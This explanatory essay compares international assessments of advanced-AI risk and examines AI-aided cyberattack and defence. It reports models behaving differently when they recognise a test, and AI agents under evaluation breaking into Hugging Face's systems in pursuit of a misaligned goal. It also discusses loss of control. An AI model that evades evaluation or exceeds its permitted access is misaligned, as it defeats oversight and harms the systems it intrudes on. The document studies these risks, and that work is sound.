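# What scientific assessments of advanced AI agree on: the risks, their size, and the responses

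## Who assesses AI risk, and what their reports are allowed to say

Since 2023, governments have asked groups of scientists to review the research on the dangers of advanced AI, as they have long done for climate change. The two international assessments to come of this so far are the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition, and a preliminary report published in July 2026 by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. Both discuss cyberattacks, biological misuse, disinformation and the loss of human control over AI systems. How far this overlap reflects a scientific consensus on AI risk depends on who wrote the reports, who could overrule the writers, and what the writers were allowed to say.

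### The systems under assessment

Both assessments deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do, or that developers can adapt to do, many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Task-specific AI does one job, such as screening eye scans for signs of diabetic disease. A general-purpose model can still be limited to one field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can use such models for several different problems in biology.

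A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology improves. Few organisations can build one. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector.

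An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards goals using tools, with little human direction at each step. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent may search files, run code and send messages before anyone looks, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

### Two mandates

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the first assessment in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The United States, whose companies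 develop many of the frontier models, has no nominee on the 2026 list. The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage largely to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

The UN panel has a wider remit and a firmer legal basis. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, August 2025), member states asked for an annual assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel may also write shorter thematic briefs. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, over 2,600 people from more than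 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

The resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain, so its members also treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their mandate wherever it touches military matters. This restriction matters for any comparison of risks. The panel's first full annual report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives the meeting's place and month as New York in May.

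### Who writes, and who has the final say

About 30 people write the International AI Safety Report: the Chair, two lead writers, the leads for each chapter and a writing group. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the governments' nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. None of these readers has a veto. The nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. Bengio, the Chair, is ultimately responsible for the report. The figure of over 100 experts therefore includes advisers as well as authors, and nominating someone does not mean that a government has endorsed the report.

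The UN panel works more like a committee. Its members split into seven working groups, whose drafts and meetings were open to the whole panel, and the full panel met weekly. After a gathering in Madrid in April 2026, a smaller group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chairs the panel with Bengio. In June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she told member states that any panel member can challenge wording, add evidence, or record that they cannot support a formulation. The panel has full discretion over the text. A UN secretariat provides support, but no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

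Governments have much more control at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that government involvement gives an assessment political standing, but too much of it damages scientific credibility. Government involvement also takes time. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, while the members of the AI panel, by Ressa's account, wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. Working that fast means going without governments' agreement. A government that has approved an IPCC summary can hardly disown it afterwards, but no government has accepted any part of either AI assessment.

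These procedures explain the reports' disclaimers. The International AI Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The UN panel's text represents "a broad consensus among its members", but none of the 40 has to endorse every point. A sentence in the UN text is therefore evidence that the panel as a body let it stand, but not that any particular member believes it.

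When Ressa presented the report to journalists at the United Nations on 1 July, she called its contents the minimum on which all the members agree, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The written disclaimer is weaker and is the safer guide. Her account of the drafting is still plausible: when 40 people from different fields have to agree, the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and the text moves towards the centre. This should reduce the presence of both the most alarmed and the most sceptical views.

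Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has published no method for reaching conclusions, no threshold for consensus and no account of how it handles minority positions, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. Ressa had told member states that dissent "stays visible", but Tucker and colleagues found that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. They ask for graded language to show how strong the evidence is for each claim. They also want members to publish their individual declarations of interest, a request strengthened by Oweke's observation that four of the 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology companies. Under the drafting principles in the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers of that report should explain where and why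 experts disagree, and the text may include dissenting views.

The two assessments have separate mandates but share people and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report, for instance for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

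### Why neither recommends policies

The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they may inform a decision but not recommend one. Bengio and colleagues work under a similar limit and make no specific policy recommendations. At the July launch, several journalists pressed the co-chairs on this. One asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations are not the panel's role, and that making them would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply the scientific evidence. Ressa gave the more practical reason that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

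The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties, to handle the political side of the work. A reporter from the news agency AFP doubted that this division would work, since the IPCC's scientists had spent years describing the climate problem without much effect on policy. Bengio answered that the Dialogue exists to deal with policy, and that scientists remain free to argue for policies as individuals. Bengio added that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. How well the arrangement works depends on the Dialogue, which has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

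In practice, informing and advising are hard to separate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to giving advice when it writes that bringing neglected languages into AI systems requires targeted investment, and that national AI safety institutes may help to build capacity. The rule prevents the authors from ranking the options or telling a government to adopt one. The absence of a recommendation from either text therefore doesn't mean that its authors think nothing should be done.

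### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe the governments they are written for as facing an evidence dilemma. Acting before the evidence is clear may entrench poor measures, while waiting may leave too little time to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues give the two dangers equal space. The UN panel's executive summary focuses on the second, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide.

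Evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, as Bengio said at the July launch, and the systems keep changing in the meantime. Developers hold much of the relevant data, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The tests have also become less trustworthy, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

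The assessments lag behind the systems they describe. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and the figures in the UN report run to May 2026. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate holds, agents one year after a report's cut-off date will be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long as those it describes. Any statement in either report about what AI systems cannot yet do therefore needs a date.

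### Five questions inside one agreement

The claim that experts agree about an AI risk can mean at least five things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. Does the risk belong on the list? A yes commits an assessor only to the view that the harm is possible and worth studying.
2. How would the harm come about? The answer names who or what acts, by which steps, and which safeguards fail along the way.
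3. What has anyone observed so far? Bengio and colleagues note that the record is uneven: some risks have robust data behind them, while others rest on laboratory studies, modelling or theory.
4. How likely is the harm, and how severe would it be? People who agree that an outcome would be catastrophic can still differ widely on its probability.
5. What should governments, companies or anyone else do about it? The answer depends on values and costs as well as on evidence, and it is the one that the two international assessments leave to others.

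Both assessments list loss of control, but they define it differently. The UN panel defines it as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that.

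That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on its first thematic brief, reports Bengio's view that three conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what developers or users intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the intrusion happened but dispute this explanation. They argue that the panel has recast a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

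Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. According to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried about its severity. The panel does not predict severe loss of control in its brief, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as reassuring either. For possible responses, the panel reviews practices from other high-risk fields, such as incident reporting in aviation and medicine, and warns that these may not be enough for more capable agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson would start with the company's liability.

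## Which risks appear on every list, and which do not

Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control appear in both international assessments and in the EU's rules for the most capable models. Beyond these, the lists differ, in large part because their authors grouped risks differently and chose different scopes. A risk's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that its authors think it unimportant.

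### The lists side by side

Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three groups. The first, malicious use, covers criminal content (such as scams and blackmail), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The second, malfunctions, covers unreliable behaviour and loss of control. The third, systemic risks, covers disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own choices.

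The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranges its findings by subject instead. Its seven domains are AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. These domains cover benefits as well as risks, so readers have to pick out the risks themselves.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) how to assess the risks of their most capable models. It specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must always assess these four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter also gives about a dozen further examples,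 from privacy to the environment, that companies can draw on when compiling their own lists.

China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and wider social and ethical consequences. It lists both the spread of weapons knowledge and the loss of human control as risks.

The broadest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It gathers risks from 74 published frameworks and groups them into 24 subdomains.

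The table shows how four of these documents classify each risk. "Source of risk" marks something the EU drafters treat as a possible cause of harm rather than a risk in itself.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Code of Practice | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Security domain | Specified risk | Subdomain shared with weapons |
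| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Evidence gap; non-state actors only | Specified risk, with radiological and nuclear | Subdomain shared with cyberattacks |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Malicious use | Human rights domain | Specified risk | Subdomain |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Security domain | Specified risk | Subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Malicious use | Human rights and child safety domains | Further example | Split between two subdomains |
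| Fraud and scams | Malicious use | Brief mentions | Not named | Subdomain |
| Unreliable output | Malfunction | AI science domain | Source of risk | Subdomain |
| Job losses and inequality | Systemic risk (labour market) | Economic domain | Not named; "economic security" is an example | Subdomain |
| Dependence and lost autonomy | Systemic risk | Autonomy and child safety domain | Not named; public mental health is an example | Two subdomains |
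| Discrimination | Left out in 2026 | Human rights domain | Further example | Two subdomains |
| Privacy | Left out in 2026 | Human rights domain | Further example | Subdomain |
| Environmental damage | Left out in 2026 | Security and environment domain | Further example | Subdomain |
| Concentration of power | No category of its own | Economic and human rights domains | Further example | Subdomain |
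| Conflict or collusion between AI systems | No category of its own | Discussed under AI agents | Source of risk | Subdomain |
| Welfare of AI systems | No category of its own | Absent | Not named; "non-human welfare" is an example | Subdomain |

The first four rows have an entry in every column, but the entries don't carry equal weight. The UN panel puts biological misuse among the topics on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", while the EU drafters require every developer of a leading model to examine it. The definitions differ too. The EU drafters define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

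Sexual abuse imagery also appears in all four columns. Summaries of what the assessments agree on seldom include it, although Bengio and colleagues regard harms from AI-generated content of this kind as well documented. The lists therefore share more than the familiar four risks, but those four are the only ones the EU drafters classed as specified risks.

### How the MIT repository works

Slattery and colleagues needed a common set of categories to compare frameworks, because researchers use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

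In April 2024 the team searched a large index of academic papers and several collections of preprints, and asked experts what they had missed, which produced 17,288 documents. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded work on a single sector or a single kind of risk. Software ranked the documents by likely relevance, and two reviewers read titles and abstracts starting with the highest ranked. They stopped after 7,945 documents, when further reading no longer turned up anything useful. They then assessed 91 documents in full, of which 43 qualified. Experts later suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74.

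The team copied 1,725 risks from these frameworks, staying close to the original wording. That figure includes repeats, so if ten frameworks each list disinformation, it counts ten times. The team could assign 1,506 of the entries (87%) to a subdomain. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the online database gives the quotation and page number behind each entry, so anyone can check the sorting.

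The team based the 24 subdomains partly on a 2022 classification of language model risks by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and colleagues. They tried to fit the collected risks into its six areas and revised the scheme where entries did not fit. The most common misfits concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain for the first of these. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders using the same categories would sort the entries the same way.

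Two of the seven domains appear in more than 75% of the 74 frameworks: the safety and limitations of AI systems, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Some subdomains are much rarer. Risks from interactions between several AI systems appear in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3%, or two documents. A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covers one and the broadest 20, so none covers all 24.

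Some of the frameworks omit even a domain as wide as AI safety and limitations, so the agreement on four categories is limited to a few official documents, which mainly concern the most capable models. The counts measure how much attention each risk gets, and the repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity. A harm that is easy to name will score high whether or not it is serious, and a low score may only mean that a subject is new. The share for interacting AI systems, for example, comes from a literature that mostly concerns language models used one at a time.

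### Why the lists differ

Anyone listing AI risks must first choose how to sort them. Bengio and colleagues sort mainly by whether someone intends the harm, a system fails, or widespread use causes harm that nobody intended. The EU drafters start from what could be harmed, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Slattery and colleagues found both approaches in the literature but could not merge them, because categories based on cause did not cover specific harms and categories based on harm gave little information about causes. They therefore built two classifications. One sorts risks into the 24 subdomains, and the other sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system's release.

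Whether a list sorts risks by intent or by harm affects how it treats false information. Bengio and colleagues put propaganda under malicious use and a chatbot's invented facts under malfunctions. Slattery and colleagues also separate deliberate disinformation from inadvertent error. The harm to someone who believes the falsehood may be the same in both cases, and the UN panel, which is concerned with the public's shared sense of reality, has less reason to separate them. Sorting by intent helps identify which people and systems need restraining, while sorting by harm is more useful for deciding whom to protect.

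Some lists also include causes of risk that others leave out. Slattery and colleagues have subdomains for races between developers and for failures of governance. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed before safety in their chapter on managing risk, as an obstacle to it. Such decisions explain part of the gap between 8 risks and 24.

Much of the remaining difference between the lists comes from scope. Bengio and colleagues left out subjects such as bias and privacy in 2026 because other assessments cover them, not because they had changed their minds about them. The EU drafters consider a wide range of harms, but they count a risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. They also look for traits such as speed, chain reactions, irreversibility and the power of a few actors to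 cause disproportionate damage. A pandemic or a large cyberattack fits these traits better than a slow decline in job quality does, which may help explain why the four specified risks are all security risks of some kind.

The phrase "systemic risk" also has different meanings in different documents. For Bengio and colleagues it means harm that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. In EU law it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects large enough to matter across the EU market or society. The two lists of systemic risks do not overlap. Bengio and colleagues list risks to jobs and to human autonomy. The EU specifies four others, three of which Bengio and colleagues class as malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, as a malfunction. Two officials could therefore agree that systemic risks deserve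 priority and have entirely different risks in mind. The UN panel uses the phrase more loosely, for chatbots that flatter their users and for collusion between AI agents.

### One case under each scheme

Nobody disputes that it would be dangerous for a person with no training in biology to use a general-purpose model to work towards a biological weapon, but each scheme describes this risk differently.

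Bengio and colleagues would class the case as malicious use because the person intends harm. The model may be working exactly as its developer designed it. If the same model gave an honest laboratory worker faulty instructions that caused an accident, they would class that as a malfunction, under reliability.

The UN panel's mandate covers a novice acting as a private individual, and the panel lists the malicious use of biological technologies by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence. It would not cover a novice working for an army, even with the same weapon and the same help from the model, because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters.

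The Code of Practice places the case under its specified CBRN risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A developer has to consider this risk before anyone has attempted anything. It covers accidents as well as attacks, so it would include both the honest laboratory worker and the novice. To count as systemic, however, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it would not qualify if a much weaker model could give the same help. The Chinese framework treats the case as a risk of application, which emphasizes how people use the technology.

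The MIT scheme classifies the case by cause and by type of harm. By cause, it is a harm that a human brings about intentionally after the model's release. This combination is the most common in the database, accounting for 18% of all risks. By type, it could belong to the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons development or the one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) assign a harm to the first if it requires a human to use the AI as a weapon, and to the second if misuse, misalignment or accident could each produce it. They concede that help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

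The coders nevertheless had to pick one subdomain for each entry, and they followed the original authors' wording. "Terrorists may use AI to design a pathogen" would probably go under weapons, with a human as the cause. "AI models may provide instructions for making a pathogen" could go under dangerous capabilities, with an AI system as the cause. Both sentences describe the same event. Across the repository, authors attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. This small difference may therefore reflect how authors phrase risks more than who they believe is to blame.

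### Does the overlap count as independent confirmation?

Agreement among the lists of AI risks is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them, partly because some of the same people worked on several lists. Bengio chairs one international assessment, co-chairs the other, and helped write the EU's list. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he chaired the drafting of the safety chapter with Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. Schaake was also a senior adviser to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the MIT repository, belongs to that report's writing group.

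The documents also draw on one another. The EU drafters write that they chose their four risks "taking into account international approaches", so they intended some agreement with other lists. The UN panel cites Bengio and colleagues on the divergence of AI behaviour from human goals, the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current governance, and it cites an MIT database for its count of more than 40 types of governance instrument. The MIT repository includes two earlier reports chaired by Bengio and the 2024 version of the Chinese framework among its 74 sources, so treating it as independent support for what those documents contain would count them twice.

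Even the 74 frameworks are not fully independent of one another. Three have Weidinger as lead author, and one of these supplied the repository's starting categories. Another framework is a paper the UK government prepared for the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments singled out misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier of AI. The scientists they then commissioned to write the first International AI Safety Report were free to reject any of these concerns, but they began with a set of risks that governments had already identified.

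Surveys of experts start from the same list. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the 24 MIT subdomains in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The results can show how worrying experts find each risk, but they cannot independently confirm that these are the right 24, because the experts were given the categories. Many of the study's authors also took part as experts. Six of them helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and one, Aleksandra Korolova, is a member of the UN panel.

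A good reply to these objections is that the two international bodies draw on different people and different states. Of the 37 countries that the UN panel's members come from, 17 have no nominee on the International AI Safety Report's list of advisers, including Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. Bengio is one of the panel's 40 members. The panel also gave far more room than the earlier list did to neglected languages, children's rights and the concentration of wealth, and it treated biological misuse as an open question. Having changed so much, it could also have dropped cyberattacks or loss of control, but it kept both.

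The reply is convincing about judgement but less so about evidence. Forty people with other backgrounds looked at the same dangers and found them worth including, which makes it less likely that the list reflects the preoccupations of one circle. But both groups rely heavily on the same published research, including reports by AI companies. If an influential experiment is flawed, a second panel that cites it repeats the error. The overlap therefore supports the claim that these risks belong on a list, but adds little to what anyone knows about their size.

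Lists built from records of actual harm would provide a better check, because they do not depend on what earlier authors expected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two. One group of researchers classified 499 reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content), and another classified 135 incidents involving chatbots. These lists can also miss risks. The MIT coders found no risk that the chatbot researchers clearly attributed to deliberate human action, although other sources document criminal use of AI at length. Incident records also cannot include harms that have not yet happened, so they offer no direct check on the most extreme outcomes in the other lists.

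## Cyberattacks: a documented capability with a disputed balance between attack and defence

According to both international assessments, criminals already use AI to attack computer systems, and the models are quickly getting better at this. Neither assessment settles whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The answer matters for policy because restricting a model that mainly helps defenders would leave people less safe.

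### How AI changes attack and defence

Attackers usually pick a target, look for weaknesses in its systems, obtain code that exploits one, and stay inside long enough to steal data or do damage. Bengio and colleagues found that AI can help at several of these stages by picking out targets, writing messages that trick staff into giving up a password, finding flaws in software and producing malicious code. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to build their own. In long operations, the models lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors, so people still directed the work.

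Defenders try to find flaws before attackers do, write a fix, get users to install it, and watch for intruders. AI companies have announced agents that find and repair flaws, and some researchers suggest using AI to rewrite large programs more securely. Companies that run models also use AI to detect and block customers who ask for malicious code. These checks do not cover anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published) and runs it privately.

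A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers need only one flaw that gives them access to something valuable, while defenders have to fix the flaw without breaking anything else and then wait for users to install the fix. Companies can't easily solve this by making models refuse questions about security, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

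### What changed between February and July 2026

In February, Bengio and colleagues found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI, but they could not say whether it had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Recorded attacks had risen, but better detection would also raise the count, and incident reports rarely show how much AI contributed. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information), but its role in the theft of data and passwords seemed limited. AI had mostly made existing methods faster or cheaper to repeat.

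In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models for 80–90% of the effort in an attack, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. This is the most automated real attack the assessments describe, and they identify none that an AI system carried out from start to finish.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had newer evidence in July. Anthropic had built a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and several technology and financial firms had begun using such models to search widely used software for flaws. Within weeks, the models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program. Automated testing tools had run the affected FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw.

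The UN panel also gives more attention to who would suffer. Countries in the global South rely on foreign software and often have less capacity to recover from an attack. The panel records that criminals have used AI to assist in attacks, but it adds little to what Bengio and colleagues reported in February about actual harm, even though the evidence about capability had advanced considerably in the intervening five months.

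The February assessment reported no autonomous attacks, but this was no longer very reassuring after the break-in at Hugging Face later in July, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as inadvertent.

### What the two headline figures measure

The UN panel illustrates the rise in capability with a benchmark score and a count of repairs to the Firefox browser.

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. An AI agent receives a written description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives success rates of 22.6% for a year before its own report, 66.6% for the previous generation of models and 83.1% for the preview models of 2026.

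This is a large improvement at a fairly narrow task. The agent is told what to look for and can read the code, which real attackers often cannot. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from such tests do not reliably carry over to systems whose code is hidden. Scores can also be too high if a model saw the answers in training, or too low if the testers did not draw out its full ability. The *CyberGym* paper reports a less quoted but arguably more telling result, that the researchers' work with the agents uncovered 34 previously unknown flaws even when the best score was about 20%.

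*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later and broader test, built from 920 real flaws in 139 projects. It covers the whole sequence of finding a flaw, proving that it exists and repairing it, so it measures repair, which defenders need, as well as the skills they share with attackers.

The Firefox figure comes from Mozilla, which makes the browser. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Mozilla credited 271 of them to work with Mythos Preview. Of those, 180 were high severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if a user visited a malicious page. The UN panel calls the increase a 1,000% surge, but its own numbers imply a larger one. Going to 423 fixes a month is a rise of 1,310% from the panel's higher starting figure of 30,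 and about 2,000% from its lower one of 20.

Better models were only part of the reason. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* quotes Mozilla as saying that its engineers had also become much better at steering the models and filtering out bad results. In a post of 7 May, excerpted by the programmer Willison (2026), Mozilla recalls that a few months earlier AI-generated bug reports had been known mostly as "unwanted slop", quick to produce but slow to check. The April count includes flaws that had been in the code for years, so it is a poor guide to how many Mozilla will find in an ordinary month once it has cleared the old ones. It also does not measure how many of the flaws anyone had used in an attack.

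### Who gains, and for how long

Firefox provides the best evidence that AI could favour defenders. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, the browser's chief technology officer, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is plausible if a program contains a limited number of serious flaws. Each repair permanently removes one, so defenders who search first and thoroughly could leave attackers very little to find. The old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg suggest that AI can find flaws that years of human review and conventional testing missed.

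But Firefox is a favourable case. Mozilla has its own security team and early access to a leading model, yet it still described making the many repairs as "a lot of work and long days". Many widely used programs have far fewer people maintaining them. A repair also protects only those who install it. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry report that attackers are exploiting newly disclosed flaws faster, which leaves less time to install the fix. The UN panel's examples include a model that produced reliable attacks from publicly disclosed flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. An organisation that updates slowly could therefore become less safe as the search for flaws speeds up, at least for a while.

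Attackers can also adopt new tools more easily than defenders, because they can try again if a tool fails. A hospital or power company needs to know that an AI security tool is reliable before depending on it, and there is no standard way to check.

Official and corporate warnings have focused on this early period. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement from agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and over 100 other companies warned in an open letter of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to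 fix weaknesses. The letter should be read with some caution because some of these companies sell both the models that create the danger and protection against it, a commercial interest the intelligence agencies do not have.

Holley and the signatories may both be right, because they are talking about different periods and different organisations. A well-staffed software project could gain an advantage over attackers in the long run, while hospitals and water plants are worse off for a few years. The evidence so far does not show how long such a period would last. Bengio and colleagues think the balance depends partly on choices about research funding, standards and who gets access to the models, the last of which matters most in the cases that follow.

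### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws that it would at first give the model only to "a limited group of critical industry partners". Anthropic wanted defenders to search important software before attackers had an equally capable tool. According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), people argued over whether the model signalled a surge in AI-aided hacking or Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal improvement.

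Mozilla's results make the strong form of the second view hard to defend, because a company that had to repair 271 flaws in its own product had little reason to invent them. The results don't show that restricting the model was the right decision, which depends on how many attackers would have used a public version and how many defenders outside the chosen group went without it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees the episode as a sign of how unevenly AI capabilities are spread across the world. It also notes that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, with no outside verification.

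OpenAI chose a different compromise in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold but would still be released broadly, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers. This lets ordinary customers use the model, but it relies on safeguards to block access to the dangerous capabilities. The announcement came about five months after Anthropic's. The two companies measure risk differently, but the interval suggests that one developer's restraint gives defenders months of extra time at most.

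Governments also influence these releases, though less visibly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American systems, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, companies no longer decide alone between open and restricted release, and outsiders cannot easily judge the reasons for the decision.

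### The December exchange over cryptography

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break it. By July, researchers at Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither result affected any system in use.

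Different findings, which the companies have not published, alarmed officials in December. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI write that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well.

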